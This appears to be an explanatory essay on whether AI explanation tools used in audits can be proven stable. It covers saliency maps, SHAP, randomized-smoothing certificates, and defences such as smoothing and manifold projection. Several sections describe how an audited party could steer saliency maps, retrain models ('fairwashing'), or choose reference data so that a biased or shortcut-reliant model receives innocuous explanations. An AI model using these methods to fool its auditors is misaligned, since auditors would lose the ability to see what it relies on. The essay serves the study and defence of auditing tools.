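# Provable stability guarantees as a requirement for AI auditing tools

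## What explanation tools do in an audit, and what it means for one to be stable

An explanation tool is any method that reports why an AI model gave an output, or which of the model's parts produced it. The most common kind scores each piece of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it mattered to one prediction. A set of these scores is called an attribution, and an attribution drawn over an image is called a saliency map. Auditors use explanation tools when judging whether a system is fit to deploy, because nobody can tell why a large neural network gave an output just by reading its millions of parameters. A tool is stable if its explanation stays the same under changes that ought to be irrelevant. Researchers can now prove stability for some tools and some kinds of change.

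Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier scores well on test images, and an auditor wants to know whether it does so by recognising the disease, so they look at saliency maps for patients it flagged correctly. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports such maps for one real model. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers, consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, often the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. A finer map computed from gradients highlighted similar regions, but also heart-monitor wiring, breathing tubes and annotations on the image.

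An auditor who saw only the coarse maps might well have approved the model, reasoning that the map highlights diseased tissue, so the model relies on diseased tissue and will keep working at a hospital with different equipment. The hospital cares about that last conclusion, but testing it directly takes a lot of data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors carry over between hospital systems. By contrast, computing a gradient map takes one backward pass through the network.

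The inference fails if the map does not match what the model computes, since the model may then be relying on the wiring even though the map highlights the lungs. It also fails if the map depends on details that should not matter. Suppose that noise too faint for a radiologist to see would have moved the highlight from the lungs to a corner of the image without changing the diagnosis. The auditor then has little more reason to believe that the model relied on the lungs than on the corner. The auditor also has to allow for the possibility that someone chose those details deliberately, because the audited party, the system's developer or deployer, wants to pass.

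Explanations do sway judgements of this kind. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations helped the students because they correctly showed what the model was relying on. The experiment included no misleading explanations, and there is little reason to think the students would have spotted one.

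### How the tools arrive at their scores

The simplest saliency map asks how fast the model's score for a class would move if one pixel changed a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined it for colour images as

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

where S is the class score and I(i, j, c) is the value of pixel (i, j) in colour channel c. The justification is that a smooth function looks like a straight line close up, and in a linear model the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel.

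"Close up" is the weak point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although the output depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

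IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always sum to the change in output, and they depend on the baseline. If the path starts at x′ = 1 instead, the score for x is zero.

LIME, the tool in the husky experiment, needs no gradients at all. It cuts an image into patches, greys out random subsets of them, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. As a formula,

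ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the real model, g is a candidate simple model (usually linear, with few terms), L measures how badly g imitates f on the altered copies, πₓ weights the copies by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights of the chosen g are the explanation. Two runs may not agree exactly because the copies are random, though Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this sampling noise.

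SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. Each feature's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

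M is the number of features, S runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with features missing, so in practice SHAP fills the gaps from reference data and averages the outputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores have three properties they consider desirable, one being that the scores sum to the model's output. The scores are unique only once someone has chosen how to fill the gaps. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its reference average. Suppose a loan model adds half a point per thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 40 thousand. The applicant's income scores +5 if the reference group averages 30 thousand and −5 if it averages 50 thousand.

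Circuit discovery examines a network's components rather than its input. It searches for a circuit, a subset of those components that produces a given behaviour, typically by disabling the others and checking whether the behaviour persists.

### What can change while the model's behaviour does not

In the loan example, changing the reference data changed the explanation. Changes in three other places can also alter what the auditor sees without affecting the model's ordinary behaviour.

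The input is the most studied of these. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of x but receives a different prediction, so f(x) ≠ f(x′). An attack on an explanation leaves the prediction unchanged and alters the explanation instead. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) writes this as f(x) = f(x′) but h(x) ≠ h(x′), where h is the attribution. Because the prediction stays the same, monitoring for wrong predictions will not detect the attack.

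The set of revealed features can change too. Many tools in effect select features, such as the top quarter of an image's patches, and an auditor can test the selection by hiding everything else and running the model again. But the model's label may change when more of the image is revealed. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a photograph that an image model labels "goldfish". The model gives the same label when it sees only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but adding one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

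An explanation can also change because the model's parameters change. This can happen without anyone intending it, since two different parameter settings may compute the same function and training may land on either one, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Some attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), can give two such networks different scores. Gradients and integrated gradients always give them the same scores, a property called implementation invariance. This holds only if the networks agree on every possible input. Two models that agree only on ordinary inputs can have quite different gradients, so an audited party might be able to alter a model to get a better-looking explanation without changing how it behaves on those inputs.

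The reference or example data means the baseline in integrated gradients, the background sample in SHAP, and the examples a researcher uses to look for a circuit. These are easy to overlook because they are not part of the deployed system.

A perturbation is a bounded change of any of these kinds, and a threat model is a statement of what may change, by how much, and who may change it. An auditor needs a threat model before asking whether a tool is stable, because different people control different changes. A stranger can submit a doctored X-ray, but normally only the audited party can replace the model. Either the auditor or the audited party could supply the reference data, but the audited party may be the only one that has any.

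### Stability and faithfulness

"Stable" has two main meanings in this literature. Map stability means that the attribution itself stays the same when the input changes slightly: h(x′) agrees with h(x) for every x′ within some distance of x. What counts as agreement needs spelling out, for instance that the same pixels stay in the top tenth. Feature-addition stability concerns the prediction. It means that the model's prediction from the highlighted features survives when further features come into view. In the notation of Xue and colleagues, an explanation φ(x) is a mask of ones and zeros over the features, and it is stable if

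f(x ⊙ α) ≅ f(x ⊙ φ(x)) for every mask α that contains φ(x)

where ⊙ hides the features marked zero and ≅ means "gives the same class". Brute force cannot check this. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation highlights 16, there are 2⁴⁸ larger masks, about 280 trillion.

Neither property implies the other. A map can stay the same under noise even though adding a seventeenth patch to the sixteen it highlights changes the prediction. A set of patches can also preserve the prediction no matter which patches are added, even though slight noise would have made the tool pick a different set.

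Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and the hospital's auditor was relying on it. It is also harder to measure. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten features per case, so they knew in advance which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. For a deep network, the right answer isn't known in advance. The usual substitute is to delete the highlighted pixels and check whether the model's confidence drops, but it may also drop because the network was never trained on images with missing pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

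A tool can be perfectly stable without being at all faithful. Suppose a tool ignores both the image and the model and always returns the same map, a bright disc in the middle. It would pass any test of map stability, because changing the input, the model or the reference data would never change the map. On chest X-rays the map might even look sensible, since the lungs take up the middle of the picture. Xue and colleagues note a similar case for feature-addition stability, where an explanation that highlights every feature is trivially stable because there are no features left to add.

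Nearly constant maps occur in practice. When Anani and colleagues measured how much of each attribution they could prove stable, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation did very well at the final layer of ResNet-18, a common network, because both produced nearly constant grid patterns. On composites of four pictures, where a good map should pick out the picture containing the class in question, these maps did no better than chance.

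Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. If a model's sensitivity to its pixels changes sharply around some input, a faithful gradient map will change sharply too, and a tool that smooths out those changes omits something true about the model. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a literature review, recommends combining stability tests with deletion experiments and blinded evaluation by clinicians. That seems right, since a tool that highlights the same disc in the middle of every image, regardless of how the model works, would pass a stability test.

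### Certificates and how they differ from tests

An auditor can test stability by adding noise, or by running an algorithm that searches for the most damaging small change, and reporting how often the result moves. This gives a measured robustness score, and a perfect score means only that the search found no failure. Work on adversarial examples gives reason for caution. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount that researchers proposed many defences that resisted the attacks of the day, but stronger attacks later broke most of them.

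A certificate is a proof that a result does not change under any perturbation of a given kind up to a given size, though some certificates hold only with a stated confidence. The largest size it covers is called the certified radius. A certificate rules out every failure within that radius, which a good test score cannot do because testing may miss some.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get one for a large network, and it is easiest to see with a plain classifier. Start with any classifier f and an image x. Make many copies of x, add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, let f classify each copy, and return the class with the most votes. This voting procedure is a new classifier, g. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class and pB the share that it assigns to the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns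 the same class for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

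The proof assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks that nobody understands. Suppose there are two classes, and we know only that f votes for class A on at least 90% of the noisy copies centred on x. An adversary then moves the centre by some δ. Of all the classifiers consistent with that 90%, the one that would lose the most A votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of A votes after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. The real f can do no worse, so with σ = 0.25 its share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

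A certificate of size 0.32 covers a change of about 82 of 255 steps to one pixel value, or about 8 steps to each of a hundred values. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is roughly a fifth of a step per value. The noise in the vote is some 300 times larger than the change it protects against. A certificate of this size therefore protects against faint, deliberate tampering, but does not cover a different scanner or a patient who has moved.

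Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that does not hold. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, returning no verdict. An abstention does not show that the image is vulnerable. Each certificate took 110 seconds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the procedure cannot certify a radius much beyond 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

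More noise raises the maximum radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1.0, it could certify a radius of 3, but on only 12% of images, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. These figures and the guarantee apply only to the smoothed classifier, g. If the audited party certifies g but deploys f because it is faster and more accurate, the certificate doesn't cover the system used on patients. The same is true of smoothed explanations, where the vote is over whether a pixel counts as important.

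A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius, but an ordinary attack can still provide information there. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed classifier on images it had classified correctly and certified. When the attack searched up to 1.5 times the certified radius, it changed the prediction for 17% of the images. At up to twice the radius, it changed the prediction for 53%. The other 47% may also have changes within that distance that would alter the prediction, but the attack didn't find any.

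## Small input changes that alter a saliency map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made the first systematic study of attacks on explanations in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at AAAI in 2019). They altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. They computed saliency maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network relative to a reference image. The network gave every altered photograph the same label as before, with almost the same confidence.

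Even random noise of this size disturbed the maps. On average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, for every method. The visible damage was smaller than that figure suggests, because the noise mostly reshuffled scores locally and left the overall shape of the map alone. Deliberate changes of the same size did move the overall shape. In one case, the network correctly labelled a trailer truck, and a small perturbation moved the highlight from the truck to a cloud above it under all three methods. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disrupt but was still vulnerable.

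Explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels have the same weakness. Influence functions estimate which training images mattered most to a prediction. In a test on pictures of roses and sunflowers, a deliberate change of the same size to the input replaced, on average, three of the five most influential training images.

### Steering a map to a chosen target

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made maps match a target of their choice. In their opening example, the map of an altered photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a variant of backpropagation that uses learned patterns. For each method, using VGG-16, an older convolutional network,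 they altered 100 ImageNet photographs to match the map of a second photograph chosen at random, so a picture of a dog might end up with the map of a cat.

The new maps closely matched their targets, and the altered photographs closely matched the originals, on three standard measures of similarity. No photograph's predicted class changed. The median change in the full list of class probabilities was about 10⁻³ for every method, so an auditor monitoring both labels and confidence would probably notice nothing. Attacks on gradient maps worked about as well on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), and attacks on LRP maps also worked on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images.

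This means that whoever supplies the hospital auditor's test X-rays can control what the maps highlight. Suppose the classifier relies on heart-monitor wiring. The developer, who has the network parameters these attacks require, could alter the X-rays so that every map highlights the lungs instead. The auditor can prevent this by collecting the X-rays independently, but that wouldn't stop the developer from altering the model.

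### Why a short step can turn the map

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to geometry. All the images to which a network gives the same score for its chosen class form a surface in the space of possible images, just as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is at right angles to the surface because moving along the surface does not change the score. A gradient map therefore shows which way the surface faces at one point. An attacker can change the map without changing the output by moving along the surface to a place where it faces another way. How far the attacker must move depends on how sharply the surface bends.

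The output surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases, because each ReLU has a corner at zero. Consider a model with two input pixels whose output is the larger of the two values, which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 0.99) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so pixel 1 gets all the credit. Changing each pixel by 0.01 to reach (0.99, 1) leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which gives all the credit to pixel 2.

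Having many pixels makes this worse, because a lot of tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single unit, S = g(w·x), where w holds the weights and g is a smooth curve. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each gradient score changes by a proportion

ε‖w‖₁ × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and spreads evenly over d pixel values, this sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In their experiments the CIFAR-10 maps were indeed harder to disrupt. The single-unit model leaves something out, though. All its scores change by the same proportion, so their ranking never changes. To scramble a map, an attacker needs a network with several units whose contributions can shift against each other.

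Ghorbani and colleagues say that the maps in their experiments are not wrong. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one input, both before and after the attack. In the two-pixel model, the output does depend only on pixel 1 at (1, 0.99) and only on pixel 2 at (0.99, 1).

### A bound that cannot serve as a certificate

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a gradient map can turn. They rescale the map h to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and replace each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

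softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the sharper the corner. If p and p₀ are two nearby images with the same output, then, under some mild-looking conditions,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| × d(p, p₀) ≤ βC × d(p, p₀)

The left side is the change in the map. The geodesic distance d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface of constant output. λmax is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value, which measures the surface's sharpest bend in any direction near p. The constant C depends on the network's weights.

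This bound has the form of a certificate, but an auditor can't get a useful number out of it. The proof gives a formula for C, which Dombrowski and colleagues never evaluate. The formula multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices in all the layers, many of them squared, and divides by the length of the shortest gradient anywhere in the neighbourhood. Suppose a network has 16 layers whose weight matrices each have size 10. The largest product is then 10³². Two arrows of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so if β and the shortest gradient both equal 1, the bound is informative only for paths shorter than about 2 × 10⁻³².

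Another problem is that an auditor can limit how much the pixels change, which is a straight-line distance, but the theorem uses the distance along the surface. In the two-pixel model these distances are 0.014 and 0.02. On a heavily folded surface the path can be far longer than the straight line, so the bound may be large even for two nearly identical images. The theorem also covers only normalised gradient maps of softplus networks. As β grows and softplus approaches the ReLU that many deployed networks use, the bound grows without limit.

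The theorem's bound on the change in the saliency map falls in proportion to β, which hints at a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues say that smaller values of β "provably result in increased robustness". This is slightly too strong, because reducing the bound does not guarantee that the actual change is smaller.

### Smoothing the explanation

Their defence, β-smoothing, leaves the deployed network unchanged and computes the map on a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, with β around 1. In the two-pixel model with β = 1, pixel 1's share of the credit goes from 0.5025 at (1, 0.99) to 0.4975 at (0.99, 1), so the map barely changes. However, the smoothed map is somewhat less faithful to the real model. At (1, 0), raising pixel 2 doesn't affect the real model's output until it reaches 1, but the smoothed map gives it 27% of the credit.

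SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradients over N randomly altered copies of the image:

h(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

where each εᵢ is a fresh draw of random noise. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that β-smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution and infinitely many copies. For deeper networks they found only that the maps look alike. β-smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes as many as there are copies, typically 10 to 50.

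Both defences worked against the attacks in the experiments. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β, the manipulated maps became more like the originals, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. They then attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an attacker who knew about the defence would. In most trials the manipulated map was further from the target than without smoothing, and the changes to the image were equally or slightly more visible. However, for most methods the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, against 1,500 for the original attacks, so a longer attack might do better.

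*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight vision networks using 1,000 images. On all eight networks, SmoothGrad maps changed roughly two to four times less than plain gradient maps under small random changes to the input. On six of the eight, SmoothGrad also scored lower on a deletion-based estimate of faithfulness. This fits the two-pixel example, but the differences between methods on this estimate were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

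None of this tells an auditor what the worst case is. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, write the worst case as

R*(x, K) = min R(x, x̃, K) over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

where R counts how many of the K top pixels survive when the image changes from x to x̃, and ρ is the largest change allowed. An attack finds one x̃. If it leaves 800 of the top 1,000 pixels in place, then R* is at most 800, and it could be zero. Finding R* exactly is probably infeasible for most modern networks.

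Levine and colleagues instead tried to prove a lower limit on R* for a slightly rescaled form of SmoothGrad, but the limit was too weak to be useful. With the customary 50 noisy copies, sampling error alone means that one pixel's saliency must exceed another's by 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the proof can guarantee that it stays higher. Using 8,192 copies removed most of that error, but the guarantee was still too weak. They had to change the method to get a usable certificate, and called the new version Sparsified SmoothGrad.

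Another option is to change how the network learns. Levine and colleagues observed that standard adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, did not make its saliency maps robust. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing filters inside the network, but tests this only on convolutional networks and mid-scale datasets.

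### Measurements on newer models

Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, but their saliency maps are not reliably more stable. The sensitivity scores from Nishankar and colleagues measure how much a map changes when small random changes are made to the input, so lower is better. The table gives average scores for two transformers and one convolutional network (ResNet-50).

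| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |

Grad-CAM++ was the most stable method on ResNet-50, but an auditor who chose it for that reason would have made a very poor choice for ViT-B/16, where it scored 17.18. A few images account for much of that score. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was about 2 and the worst image scored 523. The rerun also gave plain Grad-CAM a score of 0.27 on ViT-B/16 instead of 1.94, because it used different software and a different layer setting. A stability score therefore means little unless the auditor knows exactly which implementation produced it. These tests are also mild, because they use only three random changes per image and don't search for changes that would greatly alter the map.

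Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, to try to move its heatmaps onto irrelevant background. On ImageNet, no class probability changed by more than about 0.004. The overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, counted as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.45 to 0.55, which means roughly 60% to 70% of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so far fewer top patches moved. *eXIAA* (2025) reports another attack that altered explanations of ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, with more effect on the transformer. The attack mostly changed the models' confidence by less than 5% on average.

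Ordinary changes also destabilize saliency maps. Mirroring a photograph should mirror its map, but *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports a stability score of only 0.14 for ViT-B/16 under mirroring (higher is better). Special training raised the score to 0.27 but slightly reduced accuracy.

The usual test for language models is to paraphrase the text. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) presents a method to find which turns of a conversation led a chatbot to give an unsafe reply. The method's score for identifying the right turns, which accounts for both missed turns and false alarms, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100 when the user's messages were paraphrased. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a different attribution method: on average, 86% of the top five items remained after a paraphrase. It attributes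 the remaining variation to real changes in what the model depended on. That may be right, but a paraphrase can also change how well the tool measures that dependence, and an overlap score cannot separate the two effects.

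## Different explanations for models that behave the same

Models that behave the same can have different explanations, even on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a model predicts house prices from a table that lists floor area twice, in square metres and in square feet. One version of the model uses only the first column and adds 3,000 to the price for each square metre. Another uses only the second and adds about 279 for each square foot. A square metre is about 10.76 square feet, so both versions give every house the same price.

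A gradient map attributes the price entirely to the first column for one model and entirely to the second column for the other. SHAP does the same if it fills in missing columns by drawing each one separately from reference data, as it usually does. If a house has 100 square metres and the average is 80, its area adds 60,000 to the price relative to the average, and SHAP assigns all of that to whichever column the model uses. Any weights a and b with a + 10.76b = 3,000 also produce the same prices. If b is 1,000, then a is about −7,760, and the explanation is that extra square metres make a house cheaper.

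Each of these attributions correctly gives the weights of its model. The first two models give different prices for a house with 100 square metres and 500 square feet, one 300,000 and the other about 139,000. But no such house exists, so testing on real houses will never reveal the difference. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about prices, but it does to an auditor who must decide whether a model relies on a column it is not allowed to use.

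### How much freedom real data leaves

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version of this. An image with D pixel values is a point in a space of D dimensions, but realistic images fill very little of that space. Suppose they lie on a smooth surface S with only d dimensions, as real houses lie on a line in the two-column table. (This is not the surface of constant output from the previous section.) Take any model g and any target map t, with all map values scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then there is another model g̃, with gradient map h, such that for every x on S

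g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

The two models therefore have the same accuracy on any real test set, while the second has almost any map its maker wants.

The model's outputs on real data determine its slope in the d directions along the surface, where the image stays realistic, but not in the other D − d directions, where the image immediately leaves the data. In their proof, Anders and colleagues keep the original function on the surface near each point and add a term for each perpendicular direction, equal to the desired slope times the distance from the surface in that direction. That distance is zero for real data, so the outputs there do not change, but the slope in each perpendicular direction is now the desired one. They then join these local functions smoothly. At most d of the D map components can differ from the target, each by at most 1, which gives the bound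 d/D.

For the houses, d/D is 1/2 and the bound is weak. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, D is 784, and Anders and colleagues found that about 30 dimensions were enough to reconstruct the images well, so d/D is about 0.04. Even this bound can be too loose to be useful. If a target has a tenth of its pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero, its average squared value is only 0.025, so a completely blank map would satisfy the bound. The construction is more worrying than the bound because it matches the target exactly in about 754 of the 784 directions.

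The theorem covers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of LRP. It proves that a suitable function exists but not that anyone can find it, so Anders and colleagues also tested the manipulation in practice. They retrained networks so that the maps for all images would show the number 42. These maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point on FashionMNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the explanation method. The manipulation also worked for integrated gradients and on test images not used in the retraining. The hospital's auditor would therefore gain nothing by bringing new X-rays. A certificate against input changes would not help by itself either, because most such certificates take the model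 as given.

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered inputs, many of which are as unrealistic as the house with 100 square metres and 500 square feet. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used this to build classifiers that discriminated purely by race or gender but received innocuous explanations from both tools. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) cut the SHAP score of a sensitive feature by up to 90% without changing the model, by choosing which reference data to use.

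### Projecting the map onto the data

Given this theorem, one defence is to discard the part of the map that real data doesn't constrain. Anders and colleagues do this by projecting the gradient onto the directions along the data surface. If two models agree everywhere on the surface, their slopes along it must also agree, so their projected maps are provably identical, however the models behave elsewhere.

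In the house example, both models' projected maps give about 26 to the square-metre column and 276 to the square-foot column. The manipulation no longer works, but the split now comes from the units of measurement, not either model. If the auditor first rescales the columns to have the same spread, each column gets half the credit.

The proof also requires the exact surface, which nobody has for photographs. Anders and colleagues estimated it for the two simpler datasets by fitting a flat patch through each image and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for that, so they trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images. The training took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They have no proof for an estimated surface, and they call estimating the surface expensive and challenging for datasets such as ImageNet. In their experiments, the projected maps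 of original and manipulated networks looked much alike. When they retrained networks to alter the projected maps, those maps still changed much less than ordinary ones.

The guarantee has two other gaps that matter in an audit. It covers integrated gradients only if every image on the path from the baseline to the input lies on the data surface, and the images in a fade from black to an X-ray presumably do not. The proof also requires the models' outputs to match exactly. If they differ even slightly, the models' slopes along the surface can differ a lot, because a very small ripple can be steep.

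### Querying only realistic inputs

SHAP compares outputs instead of slopes, so small differences between models can have little effect on its explanations if it avoids unrealistic queries. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, proposed filling in missing features only with values that fit the known ones. For a house known to have 100 square metres, the method would fill in 1,076 square feet and never 500. They found that ordinary SHAP values can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes and that their version overcomes this problem.

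Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, supplied a guarantee. Let η be the largest difference between two models on realistic inputs, B a limit on the size of any prediction, and Q the probability that a filled-in input is realistic. If f(S) and f′(S) are the two models' average outputs when only the features in S are known, then

|f(S) − f′(S)| ≤ Qη + 2B(1 − Q)

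Suppose η = 0.01 and B = 1. If a tenth of the queries are unrealistic, the bound is 0.209, about twenty times the real difference between the models. If every query is realistic, the bound falls to 0.01. A SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between pairs of such outputs, so no score can then differ between the two models by more than 0.02. The guarantee means that a manipulated model gets nearly the same scores as any honest model that behaves the same on real cases, so the auditor doesn't need an honest model for comparison.

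Lin and colleagues assume that the tool has exact information about how the features depend on one another. In practice someone has to estimate this, either with a generative model or by training a second model to predict the averages directly. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, consider the second model even harder to train than the one under audit.

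Realistic filling can also make explanations less stable when the input changes. Let L be the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, and let M measure how quickly the likely values of the missing features shift as the known ones change. Lin and colleagues' bound for f(S) is L with ordinary filling and L + 2BM with realistic filling. M is zero for independent features. For two normally distributed columns with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives M ≈ 5, and M grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The guarantee against input changes is therefore weakest for near-duplicate columns, which also give a manipulator the most room to alter explanations.

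Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores themselves can mislead, because two strongly correlated features may get similar credit even if the model uses only one. In the house example, either column reveals the other, so each gets 30,000 of the 60,000 whichever one the model uses. Their alternative, ManifoldShap, draws the missing values as ordinary SHAP does but counts only the queries that fall inside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

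v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Here v(S) replaces f(S) in the SHAP formula, and do(X_S = x_S) means setting the known features by hand without adjusting the others to match. Changes to the model outside Z cannot affect v(S), so they provably cannot change the scores. In practice, a trained classifier has to judge which inputs belong to Z, and the model's behavior on any unrealistic input it lets through can again affect the scores. Taufiq and colleagues found ManifoldShap less sensitive to correlations than earlier methods that avoid unrealistic inputs. But it can't separate duplicates, so the two columns again get equal credit as Z narrows to real houses.

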